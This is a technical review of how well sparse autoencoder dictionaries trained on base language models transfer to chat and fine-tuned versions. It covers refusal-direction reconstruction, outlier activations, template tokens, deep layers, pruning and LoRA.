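The training text mattered more than the model for reconstructing the chat model's refusal direction. A dictionary trained on the base model with conversation data, then transferred to the chat model, reconstructed this direction better than a dictionary trained on the chat model with the Pile. The transferred dictionary also had a single latent closer to the refusal direction than any latent in the chat model's Pile dictionary.

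The researchers also tested how many latents it takes to represent the direction. For each of the chat model's two dictionaries, they ranked the latents by the difference in their average activation between harmful and harmless prompts. They kept the top $k$ and fitted new weights to bring the weighted sum of their decoder directions as close as possible to $r$. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to do better than one latent from the conversation dictionary.

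The top latents were also easier to interpret in the conversation dictionary. Two of the top three were active on the template markers after a harmful request, and the other was active on the markers after a harmless one. In the Pile dictionary, the top latent was often active at the end of an assistant's response, and the second was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Only the third, which was active after harmless instructions, was clearly related to the task. The researchers looked at these latents only briefly and warn that their interpretations may be wrong.

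### How a good average can hide a missing concept

On conversations, the chat model's Pile dictionary explains 75% of the variance and recovers 95% of the loss, so its average scores give little sign of a problem with refusal. A rare concept barely affects these averages. If a concept is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens and accounts for a share $s$ of the variance on those tokens, a dictionary that misses it completely raises FVU by about $p \times s$. For a concept present on one token in a thousand, with a 10% share, that is 0.0001. The refusal direction is measured at one token per prompt, so a dictionary could lose it with almost no effect on the average.

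Rarity may also explain why the Pile dictionary lacks a good refusal latent. The researchers suggest that the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful requests. A dictionary with only 33,000 latents can reduce its training error more by using them for common concepts than for rare ones. The Pile dictionary did have a latent that was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Such a latent is more useful for representing text about harm than for representing harmful requests.

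If this explanation is right, web-text dictionaries should transfer better for concepts that are common on the web, such as computer code. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used Gemma Scope's base dictionaries to find a latent that indicates incorrect code. The latent's F1 score for detecting errors (which combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect) was 0.821 in the base model and 0.772 in the instruction-tuned model. This fits the explanation, but it is only one latent.

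A wider dictionary might also have room for rarer concepts. The dictionary in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* has 64 times as many latents as the Qwen1.5 dictionaries, and OpenAI trained it on 340 times as many tokens (136 billion). Those tokens came only from pretraining documents, yet the dictionary contains latents that control misaligned behavior in the fine-tuned models. The model and the amount of training data also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

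Conversely, some latents can still work when the average is low. The Qwen3 dictionary that explained only 50% of the variance still contained latents related to refusal, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that intervening on them flipped the outcome in all 30 test cases. The paper also gives an example of a misleadingly high reconstruction score. An earlier check had mistakenly applied the layer 27 dictionary to activations from layer 23, where it explained 82% of the variance, far more than on layer 27.

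### Larger models

The November study used one very small model and trained each dictionary only once, so chance differences between training runs could have affected the results. Later studies have looked at refusal and harmful intent in larger models.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied base dictionaries from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope to the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They selected 20 latents for each prompt and found that changing these latents' activations affected whether the model refused. They caution that some of the selected latents were hard to interpret or not clearly relevant, and suggest that training dictionaries on chat models' activations could help.

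A web-text dictionary can therefore contain latents that affect refusal, but a limited set of them may represent the refusal direction poorly. Galichin and colleagues used 64 latents from their own web-text dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and reached a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with that direction.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind held the model fixed and changed the text. They studied layer 20 of the Gemma 2 9B chat model, whose Gemma Scope dictionaries had been trained on pretraining documents formatted as user prompts. The team suspected that these dictionaries lacked chat-specific latents, so they trained them further on conversations. They then tested how well the latents could identify prompts with harmful intent, which is related to refusal but doesn't depend on whether the model refuses.

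The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. It was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. The best single latent from the original dictionaries did much worse, and training dictionaries on conversations closed only about half the gap. This confirms in a much larger model that the training text matters, but suggests that the wrong text isn't the only problem.

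Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputes that such results show that a dictionary is incomplete. Marks argues that even if a dictionary captured everything in the activations, a classifier limited to a few latents might not generalize better than an ordinary linear probe. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

Another of their tests avoids this objection, because it doesn't limit the number of latents. They trained linear probes on the dictionaries' full reconstructions and compared them with probes on the real activations. On familiar kinds of prompts, the probes on reconstructions scored only about 0.002 lower. On unfamiliar ones, they scored 0.048 lower with the original dictionaries and 0.039 lower after further training on conversations. The further training removed only about a fifth of this drop, so most of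 it probably has some other cause.

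## Why do beginning-of-text and other special tokens break transfer?

Many of these results leave out a few tokens. The July 2024 test excluded outlier-norm tokens, whose activation vectors are far longer than average, and Galichin and colleagues excluded the markers at the beginning and end of each text. Transferred dictionaries can fail badly on such tokens, and the tokens can make a dictionary's score misleading even when it reconstructs them well.

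### Massive activations and attention sinks

A few very large numbers make these vectors long. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call them massive activations. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest number is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. The massive activations occur in only two of the vector's 4,096 dimensions, and only on the first token and the first full stop or newline. In Mistral-7B and several other models, they also occur on other delimiters and on words with little meaning, such as "of".

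These numbers are necessary for the model to work, but they hardly depend on the text. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B made its perplexity infinite and cut its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values made almost no difference, so they act like constant bias terms in a network layer.

Special tokens play their main role in attention, the step in which each token copies information from earlier ones. An attention head's weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy usually puts its weight on an attention sink, a token that contributes almost nothing. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical Llama 405B prompt went to the beginning-of-text token. They argue that sinks stop the information in different tokens from blending together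 over many layers. When they removed the beginning-of-text token from Gemma 7B's input, changing one word of the prompt altered the other tokens' activations much more.

Massive activations appear abruptly in one or two early layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them in Llama 2 7B to a part of the layer that multiplies two linear functions of its input, so the output grows with the square of the input's match to one trigger direction. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention always transforms it in the same way, which brings it close to that direction. In the seven models tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and newlines attend mostly to themselves in early layers, with the same result. The details are still unsettled, as *Massive Activation Gating Channel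 in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the effect to a single input dimension and finds that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models.

Before each attention step, the model rescales every vector to a standard length:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}.$$

Dividing by a huge length shrinks everything except the massive activations, so every affected token ends up with nearly the same vector. Attention heads can then learn a fixed response to that vector.

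### Which tokens are outliers

The July 2024 researchers rescaled each model's activations to a standard average length and set a threshold for outliers. In Mistral, the average was 64 and the threshold 200. They found these outliers in about 100,000 tokens of the Pile:

| Model | Share of tokens | Which tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 0.187% | 63% beginning-of-text, 26% first newline, 11% paragraph symbols |
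| Mistral-7B chat | 0.219% | 53% beginning-of-text, 46% newlines |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B base | 0.049% | all beginning-of-text |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B chat | 0.169% | 29% beginning-of-text, 71% others in the first 10 positions |
| Gemma v1 2B base | 0.189% | all beginning-of-text |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | 0.189% | all beginning-of-text |

Multiplying the two columns shows what fine-tuning changed. In both Mistral and Qwen, the number of beginning-of-text outliers stayed about the same. In Mistral, newline outliers rose from about 49 to 101 per 100,000 tokens, and paragraph symbols were no longer outliers. In Qwen, about 120 new outliers appeared near the start of the text. Some of these may not be massive, because Qwen's threshold of 50 is only about 1.6 times its average length. Gemma's outliers did not change at all, and transfer failed even with them removed, so that failure must have another cause.

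Sun, Chen and colleagues also compared base and chat models. In LLaMA2 and Mistral-7B, the massive activations kept largely the same positions and values after fine-tuning. In Mixtral-8x7B, they disappeared from the newline token.

The set of outliers also depends on how researchers prepare the text. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B's massive activations fall on the first full stop, but move to the beginning-of-text token when the text starts with one. A comparison of two models therefore needs to include that token for both or omit it for both.

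### How large the error is

The researchers also ran the base dictionaries on the chat models with the outliers included. In each cell, the first figure leaves the outliers out and the second keeps them in:

| Chat model | Dictionary | L0 | Mean squared error | Splice loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | chat | 101 → 101 | 1,054 → 1,054 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 69.2% → 69.4% |
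| Mistral | base | 126 → 170 | 1,327 → 724,350 | 0.10 → 0.14 | 60.9% → 32.2% |
| Qwen | chat | 27 → 28 | 198 → 198 | 0.43 → 0.43 | 76.1% → 76.2% |
| Qwen | base | 18 → 46 | 344 → 67,934 | 0.24 → 0.70 | 59.2% → −160.2% |

The native dictionaries handle the outliers without difficulty. For the base dictionary on Mistral, the average error per outlier follows from the two averages and the outliers' share of tokens, 0.2187%:

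$$\frac{724{,}350 - 0.9978 \times 1{,}327}{0.002187} \approx 331 \text{ million}.$$

That is about 250,000 times the error on an ordinary token. The errors appear to be squared lengths, so the error vector on an outlier has a length of about 18,000, with activations scaled so that their average length is 64.

The same calculation for L0 gives about 20,000 active latents on each Mistral outlier, out of 131,000 in the dictionary. On Qwen it gives about 16,600, which is half the dictionary. These dictionaries use ReLU, which puts no cap on L0, so thousands of unwanted latents can each add to the reconstruction.

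Both dictionaries' rows for Mistral use the same activations, but under the usual formula for explained variance, the base dictionary's row implies a variance of about 1.07 million and the chat dictionary's row implies about 3,400. The researchers therefore probably calculated explained variance for each token and then averaged. If so, the base dictionary's error on an outlier is roughly ten times as long as the activation itself.

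### How the error spreads

Splicing in a bad reconstruction of the beginning-of-text token affects the rest of the text, because later tokens attend to that position in every remaining layer. If the reconstructed vector is too long but points in the right direction, RMSNorm removes the extra length and attention works normally. If it points in the wrong direction, two things can go wrong.

The first is that the sink attracts the wrong amount of attention. As an invented example, suppose a head gives the sink 80% of its attention and the other tokens share 20%. Attention weights depend exponentially on a match score, so if the error lowers the sink's score by 2, its share falls to

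$$\frac{0.8\,e^{-2}}{0.8\,e^{-2} + 0.2} \approx 35\%.$$

The other tokens now get 65% of the attention, more than three times their normal share, and a head that should have done almost nothing copies their information forward. The LessWrong forum post *the curious case of the bos token* demonstrates this kind of dependence. Scaling up one massive activation on the beginning-of-text token increased attention to that token in 99.9% of heads and positions from layer 4 to layer 11, and scaling it down had the opposite effect.

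The error can also change the vector that a sink token adds to later positions. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that this vector is nearly the same for every later position, so an error in it affects them all and carries into the following layers.

Mistral's splice loss rises surprisingly little for the size of the error, from 0.10 to 0.14. One possible reason is that most of the error is excess length, which RMSNorm removes. Qwen's splice loss nearly triples, so its reconstructions may point further in the wrong direction. The researchers did not measure length and direction separately, so these explanations are guesses.

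### Why the base dictionary fails on outliers

A dictionary trained without outlier activations can fail on them even when it isn't transferred to another model. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries after removing every activation more than ten times as long as the median, then tested each one on the model it was trained on, with all tokens included. When the dictionary's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-2's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a dictionary trained on all activations. For Gemma 2 2B, the loss was 3.77, compared with 3.04. On ordinary tokens, the filtered dictionaries for these two models were as accurate as the standard ones.

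A lack of examples does not explain the July 2024 failure so well. The Mistral dictionaries were trained on about 800 million tokens, and if 0.19% of those were outliers, the training data included about 1.5 million of them. The chat model's outliers must therefore differ from the base model's in a way that affects how well the dictionary works.

New outlier positions are probably not the main difference in Mistral. The dictionary receives only the vector, not its position, and massive activations make the vectors at outlier positions nearly identical. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found cosine similarities close to 1 between these vectors in Llama 2 7B. If Mistral is similar, a new outlier on a newline should look much like the ones the dictionary already handles.

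A small change of direction or length is more plausible. The figures above imply that a Mistral outlier is very roughly 25 times as long as an average activation, so a shift of 4% of its length would be as long as an average activation. That shift would give a squared error of about 4,000, far below 331 million, so the dictionary must amplify it. The encoder can do this because its biases stay fixed while the rest of each latent's input grows with the length of the activation. On a very long vector, a slight rotation could push thousands of latents above zero, which fits the estimate of 20,000 active latents.

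This explanation is still a hypothesis. One could test it directly by rotating or stretching the base model's own outliers by a few percent and counting the active latents. Repeating the test with a TopK dictionary would also be useful, since it might fail less severely. In practice, briefly training the dictionary further on the chat model's activations fixes the problem, but this doesn't establish the cause.

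### When outliers make a dictionary look too good

Outliers can also hide a bad reconstruction. Massive activations all lie in nearly the same direction, so they can give that direction most of the variance. Delisle and Tan split the reconstruction error into the part along this direction, the first principal component (PC1), and the part in all the others, which they call content:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}},$$

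where $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance. For the Qwen-2.5-7B dictionaries described earlier, $w_1$ is 99.888% and the content FVU is 33%. With almost no error along PC1, the total FVU is about $0.00112 \times 0.33 = 0.00037$, hence the 99.96% explained variance.

If someone transfers such a dictionary to a chat model and the content FVU doubles to 66%, explained variance falls only from 99.96% to 99.93%, so the transfer looks perfect. If the dictionary instead represents the content as well as before but misses 1% of the variance along PC1, explained variance falls to about 99.0%. A transfer test on a model like this should report explained variance separately for PC1 and for the content.

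Both distortions appear in the Qwen-Scope dictionaries, even on the base model they were trained for. Delisle and Tan tested them on Qwen3-8B with and without the 0.8% of activations with the largest norms. Including these activations raised one dictionary's FVU from 0.24 to 1.02 at layer 7, making it look useless, but lowered the FVU from 0.33 to 0.23 at layer 18, making the dictionary there look better than it is on ordinary tokens. The Qwen team had filtered out extreme activations during training, so these dictionaries suit only the tokens that remain.

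Leaving out the first position and special tokens solves the problem in some models but not others. Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance both ways:

| Model | All tokens | Without first position and special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The last row suggests that PC1 still dominated Galichin and colleagues' scores for Qwen2.5-7B after they excluded special tokens. This could partly explain why they found unusually small transfer losses for that model. Filtering by vector length, as the July 2024 researchers did, is safer because it doesn't require knowing where the outliers are.

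PC1 can also distort comparisons between dictionaries. A TopK dictionary can build PC1 from many combinations of latents, and each training run produces a different one. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second dictionary trained on the same model. Someone comparing a base dictionary with a chat dictionary could easily mistake this mismatch for an effect of fine-tuning. Delisle and Tan avoid the problem by removing PC1 before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. When they trained crosscoders, which learn one dictionary jointly for two sets of activations, on an intermediate and a final checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, removing PC1 raised the share of top latents that recurred across training runs from 2.7% to 93%.

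### Chat-template tokens

The markers in the chat template do not necessarily have unusually long vectors, but a base model may have seen them rarely or never, and a dictionary trained on ordinary documents will not have learned to represent them. Researchers also cannot leave them out as safely as the beginning-of-text token, which carries almost no information about the text. The refusal direction, for example, comes from the last template token.

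Several results suggest that chat models perform important computation at special tokens. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025) trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The latents specific to the chat model suggested that template tokens play a distinct role. Li, Ye and colleagues (*Breaking the Block*, 2025) found that changing latents on special tokens could improve a model's responses.

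Template tokens also make it harder to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the weights. A marker that meant little to the base model gets most of its meaning from fine-tuning. The base model's activation on that marker may be easy or hard to reconstruct for reasons unrelated to conversation, which makes it a poor baseline for the chat model.

Li and colleagues trained dictionaries directly on instruction-tuned models, using complete conversations formatted with the chat template. On Qwen2.5-7B, their method reached a reconstruction error of 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 5.20 for a dictionary trained on blocks of text from the Pile. An earlier version of the paper, *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models* (2025), reports 1.51 for a dictionary trained on the same conversations joined into blocks of 2,048 tokens. Most of the improvement therefore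 came from switching to conversations, and the rest from processing each one separately.

Li and colleagues attribute the second gain to preventing tokens from attending to unrelated conversations earlier in the block. Outliers could also explain it. When each conversation starts its own sequence, the training data contain many more first tokens, and in Qwen2.5-7B first tokens can have an enormous effect on the average error.

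An average over all tokens can't show how much of the gain comes from the template. Li and colleagues also define a separate error for special tokens. A transfer test could similarly compare base and native dictionaries on the chat model, with separate scores for the beginning-of-text token, the template markers, the user's text and the response. The July 2024 test came closest, with separate scores for prompts and answers but none for the template markers.

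## Which fine-tuned models and which layers does transfer fail on?

Transfer fails most clearly, and in both directions, on Gemma v1 2B, a small open model that Google released in 2024. In other models, the problems are mostly at the last layers. The Gemma result comes from *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., July 2024).

### Gemma v1 2B

Kissane and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,768 latents on layer 9 of each version of the model. They tested both dictionaries on the Pile, excluding tokens with outlier norms.

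| Model | Dictionary | L0 | Clean loss | Splice loss | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | base | 39 | 2.11 | 0.45 | 95.63% | 77.6% |
| base | chat | 6,928 | 2.11 | 96.19 | −832% | −266,213% |
| chat | chat | 60 | 3.13 | 0.06 | 99.40% | 79.1% |
| chat | base | 219 | 3.13 | 6.99 | 25.32% | −1,499% |

Each dictionary works well on its own model, so poor training does not explain the failed transfer. On the chat model, the base dictionary raises the loss from 3.13 to 10.12. Giving all of Gemma's 256,000 tokens equal probability would produce a loss of 12.45, so the chat model loses most of its ability to predict text when the base dictionary is spliced in. On the base model, the chat dictionary raises the loss to 98.30, which can happen only if the model gives almost all its probability to wrong tokens.

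On the chat model's own answers to Alpaca instructions, the base dictionary has a splice loss of 19.13, compared with 0.40 for the native dictionary, so unfamiliar text doesn't explain the failure either.

Always guessing the average activation gives an explained variance of 0%, so a negative score means the reconstruction is worse than that guess. At −1,499%, the squared error is about 16 times the variance, so the error vector is about four times as long as the activation's typical distance from the average. For the chat dictionary on the base model, the error vector is about 50 times that distance.

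A score this bad means the dictionary is adding large vectors that don't belong. If it only lacked the right directions, most of its latents would stay inactive and it would score around zero. The toy dictionary from earlier also adds too much if ReLU replaces TopK. The activation $(3, 4)$ then turns on all three latents, at 3, 4 and 5, and their contributions sum to $(6, 8)$, twice the correct length. In Gemma, the chat dictionary has 60 active latents on the chat model but 6,928 on the base model, a fifth of the dictionary.

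One possible cause is a difference between the two models' average activations. The encoder's biases suit the model it was trained on. If the other model's activations are all displaced in the same direction, each latent's input shifts by a constant amount on every token, and thousands of latents could become active at once. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by subtracting the difference between the two averages before applying the dictionary and seeing whether L0 returns to normal.

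### Did the weights change too much?

Kissane and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the difference between the weights of Gemma v1 2B's base and chat versions, which is unusually large compared with that of other fine-tuned models. They base this on a comparison by Tom Lieberum, the lead researcher on Gemma Scope.

A large change in the weights is a plausible cause, but the evidence is one pair of models where transfer failed and two where it didn't, and any other unusual property of Gemma v1 2B would explain the failure equally well. The cause is unlikely to be a trait of the whole Gemma family, because Lieberum and colleagues found that base dictionaries transfer to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They also seem to transfer to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* uses a new dictionary trained on the chat version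 of Gemma v1 2B, but reuses a base dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, where it raised the loss by nearly the same amount in the base and chat versions.

Weight distance is also an imperfect explanation because it treats all weights alike. Weights above layer 9 can't affect layer 9's activations, and a large change in a weight that rarely receives a strong input has little effect anywhere.

Pruned models can be used to test weight distance separately. Pruning sets some weights to zero without new training. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, so it changes the weights by the smallest possible total distance for a given number of zeros. Another method, Wanda, also accounts for the strength of each weight's inputs. It moves the weights at least as far as magnitude pruning does but tends to disturb the activations less.

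Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, applied Gemma Scope dictionaries to Gemma 2 2B before and after removing half its weights. The FVU rose from 0.267 to 0.373 with Wanda and to 0.533 with magnitude pruning, even though magnitude pruning changed the weights less. Total weight distance can therefore wrongly rank two models by how well dictionaries transfer to them. Fine-tuning changes weights in a different way from pruning, so this result doesn't rule out Lieberum's explanation for Gemma v1.

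Chat training can apparently disturb a dictionary more than deleting half of a model's weights does. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used Wanda to prune half of Gemma 2 2B's weights. At layer 12, the original dictionary explained 86.7% of the variance in the residual stream, and a dictionary trained on the pruned model explained 88.3%. That gap of 1.6 points is much smaller than the 8.3 points between the base and native dictionaries on Mistral's chat version, though the comparison is rough because the models and dictionaries differ.

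A dictionary can score well on a pruned model that no longer works. When Borobia and colleagues removed half of Gemma 3 1B's weights with Wanda, the model's perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020, but the dictionary's FVU rose only from 0.011 to 0.024. The low FVU on the unpruned model suggests that a few directions hold most of the variance, in which case damage to the others would barely change the score.

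### Fine-tuning for mathematics and code

Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tested base dictionaries on two models fine-tuned for specific domains rather than for chat: MetaMath-Mistral-7B, which is Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems, and a version of Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code. They used existing dictionaries, at layer 8 for Mistral and layer 6 for Gemma, and text from each dictionary's original training data. They excluded outliers when measuring loss and explained variance.

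| Model | L0 | Clean loss | Splice loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 83 | 1.78 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 90 | 1.94 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Gemma v1 2B base | 54 | 2.65 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Gemma v1 2B, Python | 85 | 3.29 | 4.21 | −10.27 |

The Mistral result is similar to the one for Mistral's chat version, where the base dictionary's explained variance fell from 68.1% to 60.9% and the splice loss hardly changed. Training on mathematics seems to have worsened the dictionary's fit about as much as chat training did. However, Kutsyk and colleagues had no native dictionaries for comparison, and they didn't test on mathematics, where the fine-tuned model may differ most from the base model.

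The Gemma result is weak evidence about the effect of Python training, because the developer started from the chat version of Gemma, which had already been through the training that broke transfer in the July 2024 test. In that test, the base dictionary's explained variance on the chat version was −14.99, lower than the −10.27 on the Python model. The two figures come from different dictionaries and layers, so comparing them can't show whether the Python training made transfer better or worse. Running the dictionary from the Python test on the chat version would have helped to settle this.

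The result is more useful as a replication, because a different team found the same kind of failure using someone else's dictionary at a different layer. The failure therefore doesn't depend on how Kissane and colleagues trained their dictionaries. The result also fits the idea of a general displacement, since 48.1% of the latents were never active in the test sample on the base model, compared with only 0.1% on the fine-tuned model.

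### Can one predict failure in advance?

Before applying the dictionaries, Kutsyk and colleagues measured how similar each base model's activations were to those of its fine-tuned version on the same tokens. The average cosine similarity was 0.965 for Mistral and 0.669 for Gemma. For two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity $c$, the squared length of their difference, as a share of either vector's squared length, is

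$$\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{\|x\|^2} = 2(1 - c).$$

This is 7% for Mistral and 66% for Gemma. In both models, the similarity was close to 1 on the first token and reached its usual level within a few tokens, so in Gemma the change affects ordinary tokens much more than the beginning-of-text token.

Kutsyk and colleagues suggest that either activation similarity or weight distance might predict transfer, but they call the evidence anecdotal. It covers only two fine-tuned models, so any measure that ranks them in the right order will look like a good predictor.

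A high cosine similarity can also be misleading. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of an activation's squared length lies along a direction that fine-tuning leaves alone, and that the remaining parts of the two activations have cosine similarity $c$. If the lengths haven't changed, the overall similarity is

$$s + (1 - s)\,c.$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $c = 0.6$, this comes to 0.96, even though everything outside the fixed direction has changed a lot. Subtracting the average activation first would remove much of this problem.

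*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* measures how transfer degrades as fine-tuning continues. It fine-tunes the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and applies a frozen dictionary for the original model at regular intervals. After 2,000 examples of MultiNLI, a dataset of logical inference problems, the old and new activations at layer 22 still had a cosine similarity of 0.960, but the old and new latent values had a similarity of only 0.557. Much of the drop came in the first 400 examples, after which the latents' similarity was 0.740.

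These figures measure which latents are active and how strongly, so they don't show that reconstruction failed. The dictionary had 262,144 latents, and a small rotation could have swapped one latent for a similar one that reconstructs the activation almost as well. Still, an activation similarity of 0.96 doesn't guarantee that a dictionary will describe the fine-tuned model in the same way.

Many developers now fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. There is little evidence that dictionaries transfer safely to models tuned this way. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) trained adapters of four sizes on Gemma 2 9B, ranging from 4.5 million to 36 million parameters. All four changed the activations by about the same amount. At layer 38, the average length of the change was 321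 for the smallest adapter and 331 for the largest.

Prasanth K then passed only the difference between the adapted and original activations through a Gemma Scope dictionary. At all six layers tested, the reconstruction error was longer than the difference vector. Prasanth K takes this as evidence that the dictionary can't represent what the adapters added.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the dictionary was trained on whole activations, not differences. Its thresholds and decoder bias are set for whole activations, and the decoder adds the same bias however small the input is. A fixed bias could explain why the error was largest relative to the input at layer 5, where the differences were shortest. A fairer test would apply the dictionary to the adapted model's full activations and compare the error with the error on the original model's activations.

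*SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen dictionary while fine-tuning a model with LoRA on eight tasks in turn. It penalises changes in the latents that the model used for earlier tasks, which reduced forgetting by 34% compared with the strongest published alternative. The latents therefore seem to stay useful through a good deal of training. However, the penalty holds them in place, so the result doesn't show how well a dictionary would survive ordinary LoRA training. The dictionary also covers only the output of the last layer's feed-forward network, a much narrower target than the residual stream.

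None of these studies compares enough fine-tuned models to validate a predictor of transfer failure. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses dictionaries to predict how fine-tuning on mathematics will affect a model's performance in other subjects, and its score has a correlation above 0.7 with the actual changes. That score may not predict transfer, because a model's performance could change a great deal while the dictionary still reconstructs its activations well, or the reverse.

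For now, the best way to predict whether a dictionary will transfer is probably to test it briefly on the fine-tuned model. Kissane and colleagues used at most 100,000 tokens per evaluation, which takes very little compute compared with training a dictionary. A failure like Gemma's is obvious from the L0 and splice loss, but a smaller loss, like Mistral's, is harder to judge without a native dictionary for comparison.

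### The last layers

Even when a base dictionary transfers at the middle layers, it may not at the end. The difference between two models' residual streams builds up with depth. If $f_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ adds to the stream in the base model and $f'_\ell$ is what it adds in the fine-tuned model, the difference after layer $L$ is

$$x'_L - x_L = (x'_0 - x_0) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(f'_\ell - f_\ell\right),$$

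where $x_0$ and $x'_0$ are the token embeddings. Each term includes the layer's own changed weights and its response to the changes below it. The terms could partly cancel, but in Prasanth K's adapters the average difference grew about 18-fold between layers 5 and 38. The residual stream itself usually gets longer with depth too, so the relative change grew less than that.

*DLM-Scope* has the best direct evidence on depth, because it compares base dictionaries with identically trained native ones. In the instruction-tuned version of Dream-7B, the base dictionary raised the loss noticeably more than the native one only at layer 27, the deepest of the six tested. The gap was much larger on the instruction-tuned model's own responses. The researchers suggest that at this depth the base dictionary lacks directions the model needs to follow instructions.

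Tests in the reverse direction support this, since dictionaries trained on either model had very similar effects on the base model's loss across layers when spliced into it. A dictionary trained on the instruction-tuned model apparently still covers what the base model uses, while the base dictionary misses some of what fine-tuning added.

*DLM-Scope* also reports explained variance, but that figure could easily hide a failure because the paper divides the error by the activations' average squared length instead of their variance. If the average activation accounts for 90% of that squared length, a dictionary that misses 30% of the variance still scores 97%.

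Other models show a similar pattern. The last layer was also the only exception in He and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1-8B. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, the latents changed most on all four tasks at layer 22, the deepest of the three tested.

The last layers may be more vulnerable because their activations are closest to the model's predictions, which fine-tuning changes directly. Errors there also affect the output almost directly, since few or no later layers can compensate for them. Splice loss could therefore rise more in these layers even if reconstruction were no worse than elsewhere. *DLM-Scope* helps control for this by comparing with a native dictionary at the same layer, but He and colleagues had none to compare with.

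Few other studies have tested layers this deep. Kissane and colleagues tested only middle layers, and Galichin and colleagues went no further than about 75% of each model's depth. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) still applies base dictionaries to all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B's chat version, citing the July 2024 test and Gemma Scope as justification. The Gemma Scope comparison covered only layers 9, 20 and 31 of that model, so it provides no direct evidence that base dictionaries work in the last quarter of the network.

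## Should one reuse, adapt or retrain the dictionary?

Someone with a base dictionary and a fine-tuned model can use the dictionary unchanged, train it further on the new model's activations, or train a new one from scratch. A short period of further training is probably the best option for most purposes, because it can take under 1% as much training as a full run and recovers much of what the unchanged dictionary misses.

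| Option | Training tokens | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | none | Each latent is identical for both models, so its activity is directly comparable | Anything the dictionary can't represent goes into the reconstruction error |
| Adapt | 2.5–5 million in the July 2024 test | Reconstruction improves, and each latent still has a counterpart in the base dictionary | Latents may change meaning without anyone noticing |
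| Retrain | 800 million for Mistral-7B, 4–16 billion for Gemma Scope | The result doesn't depend on what the base dictionary contained | It is expensive, and the latents no longer match the base dictionary's |

Reusing the dictionary makes sense when studying how the activity of known latents changes, as in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*. It is also convenient when comparing many fine-tuned models, as in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

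### Five million tokens instead of 800 million

The July 2024 study tested adaptation on the Mistral and Qwen chat models by continuing to train each base dictionary on the chat model's activations, using text from the Pile. Unlike the earlier evaluation, this one included the outlier-norm tokens, so the unchanged base dictionaries scored very badly.

| Chat model | Dictionary | L0 | Splice loss | Explained variance |
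|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | base, unchanged | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Mistral | base, adapted on 5 million tokens | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% |
| Mistral | chat, from scratch on 800 million | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% |
| Qwen | base, unchanged | 46 | 0.70 | −160.2% |
| Qwen | base, adapted on 2.5 million tokens | 28 | 0.39 | 74.2% |
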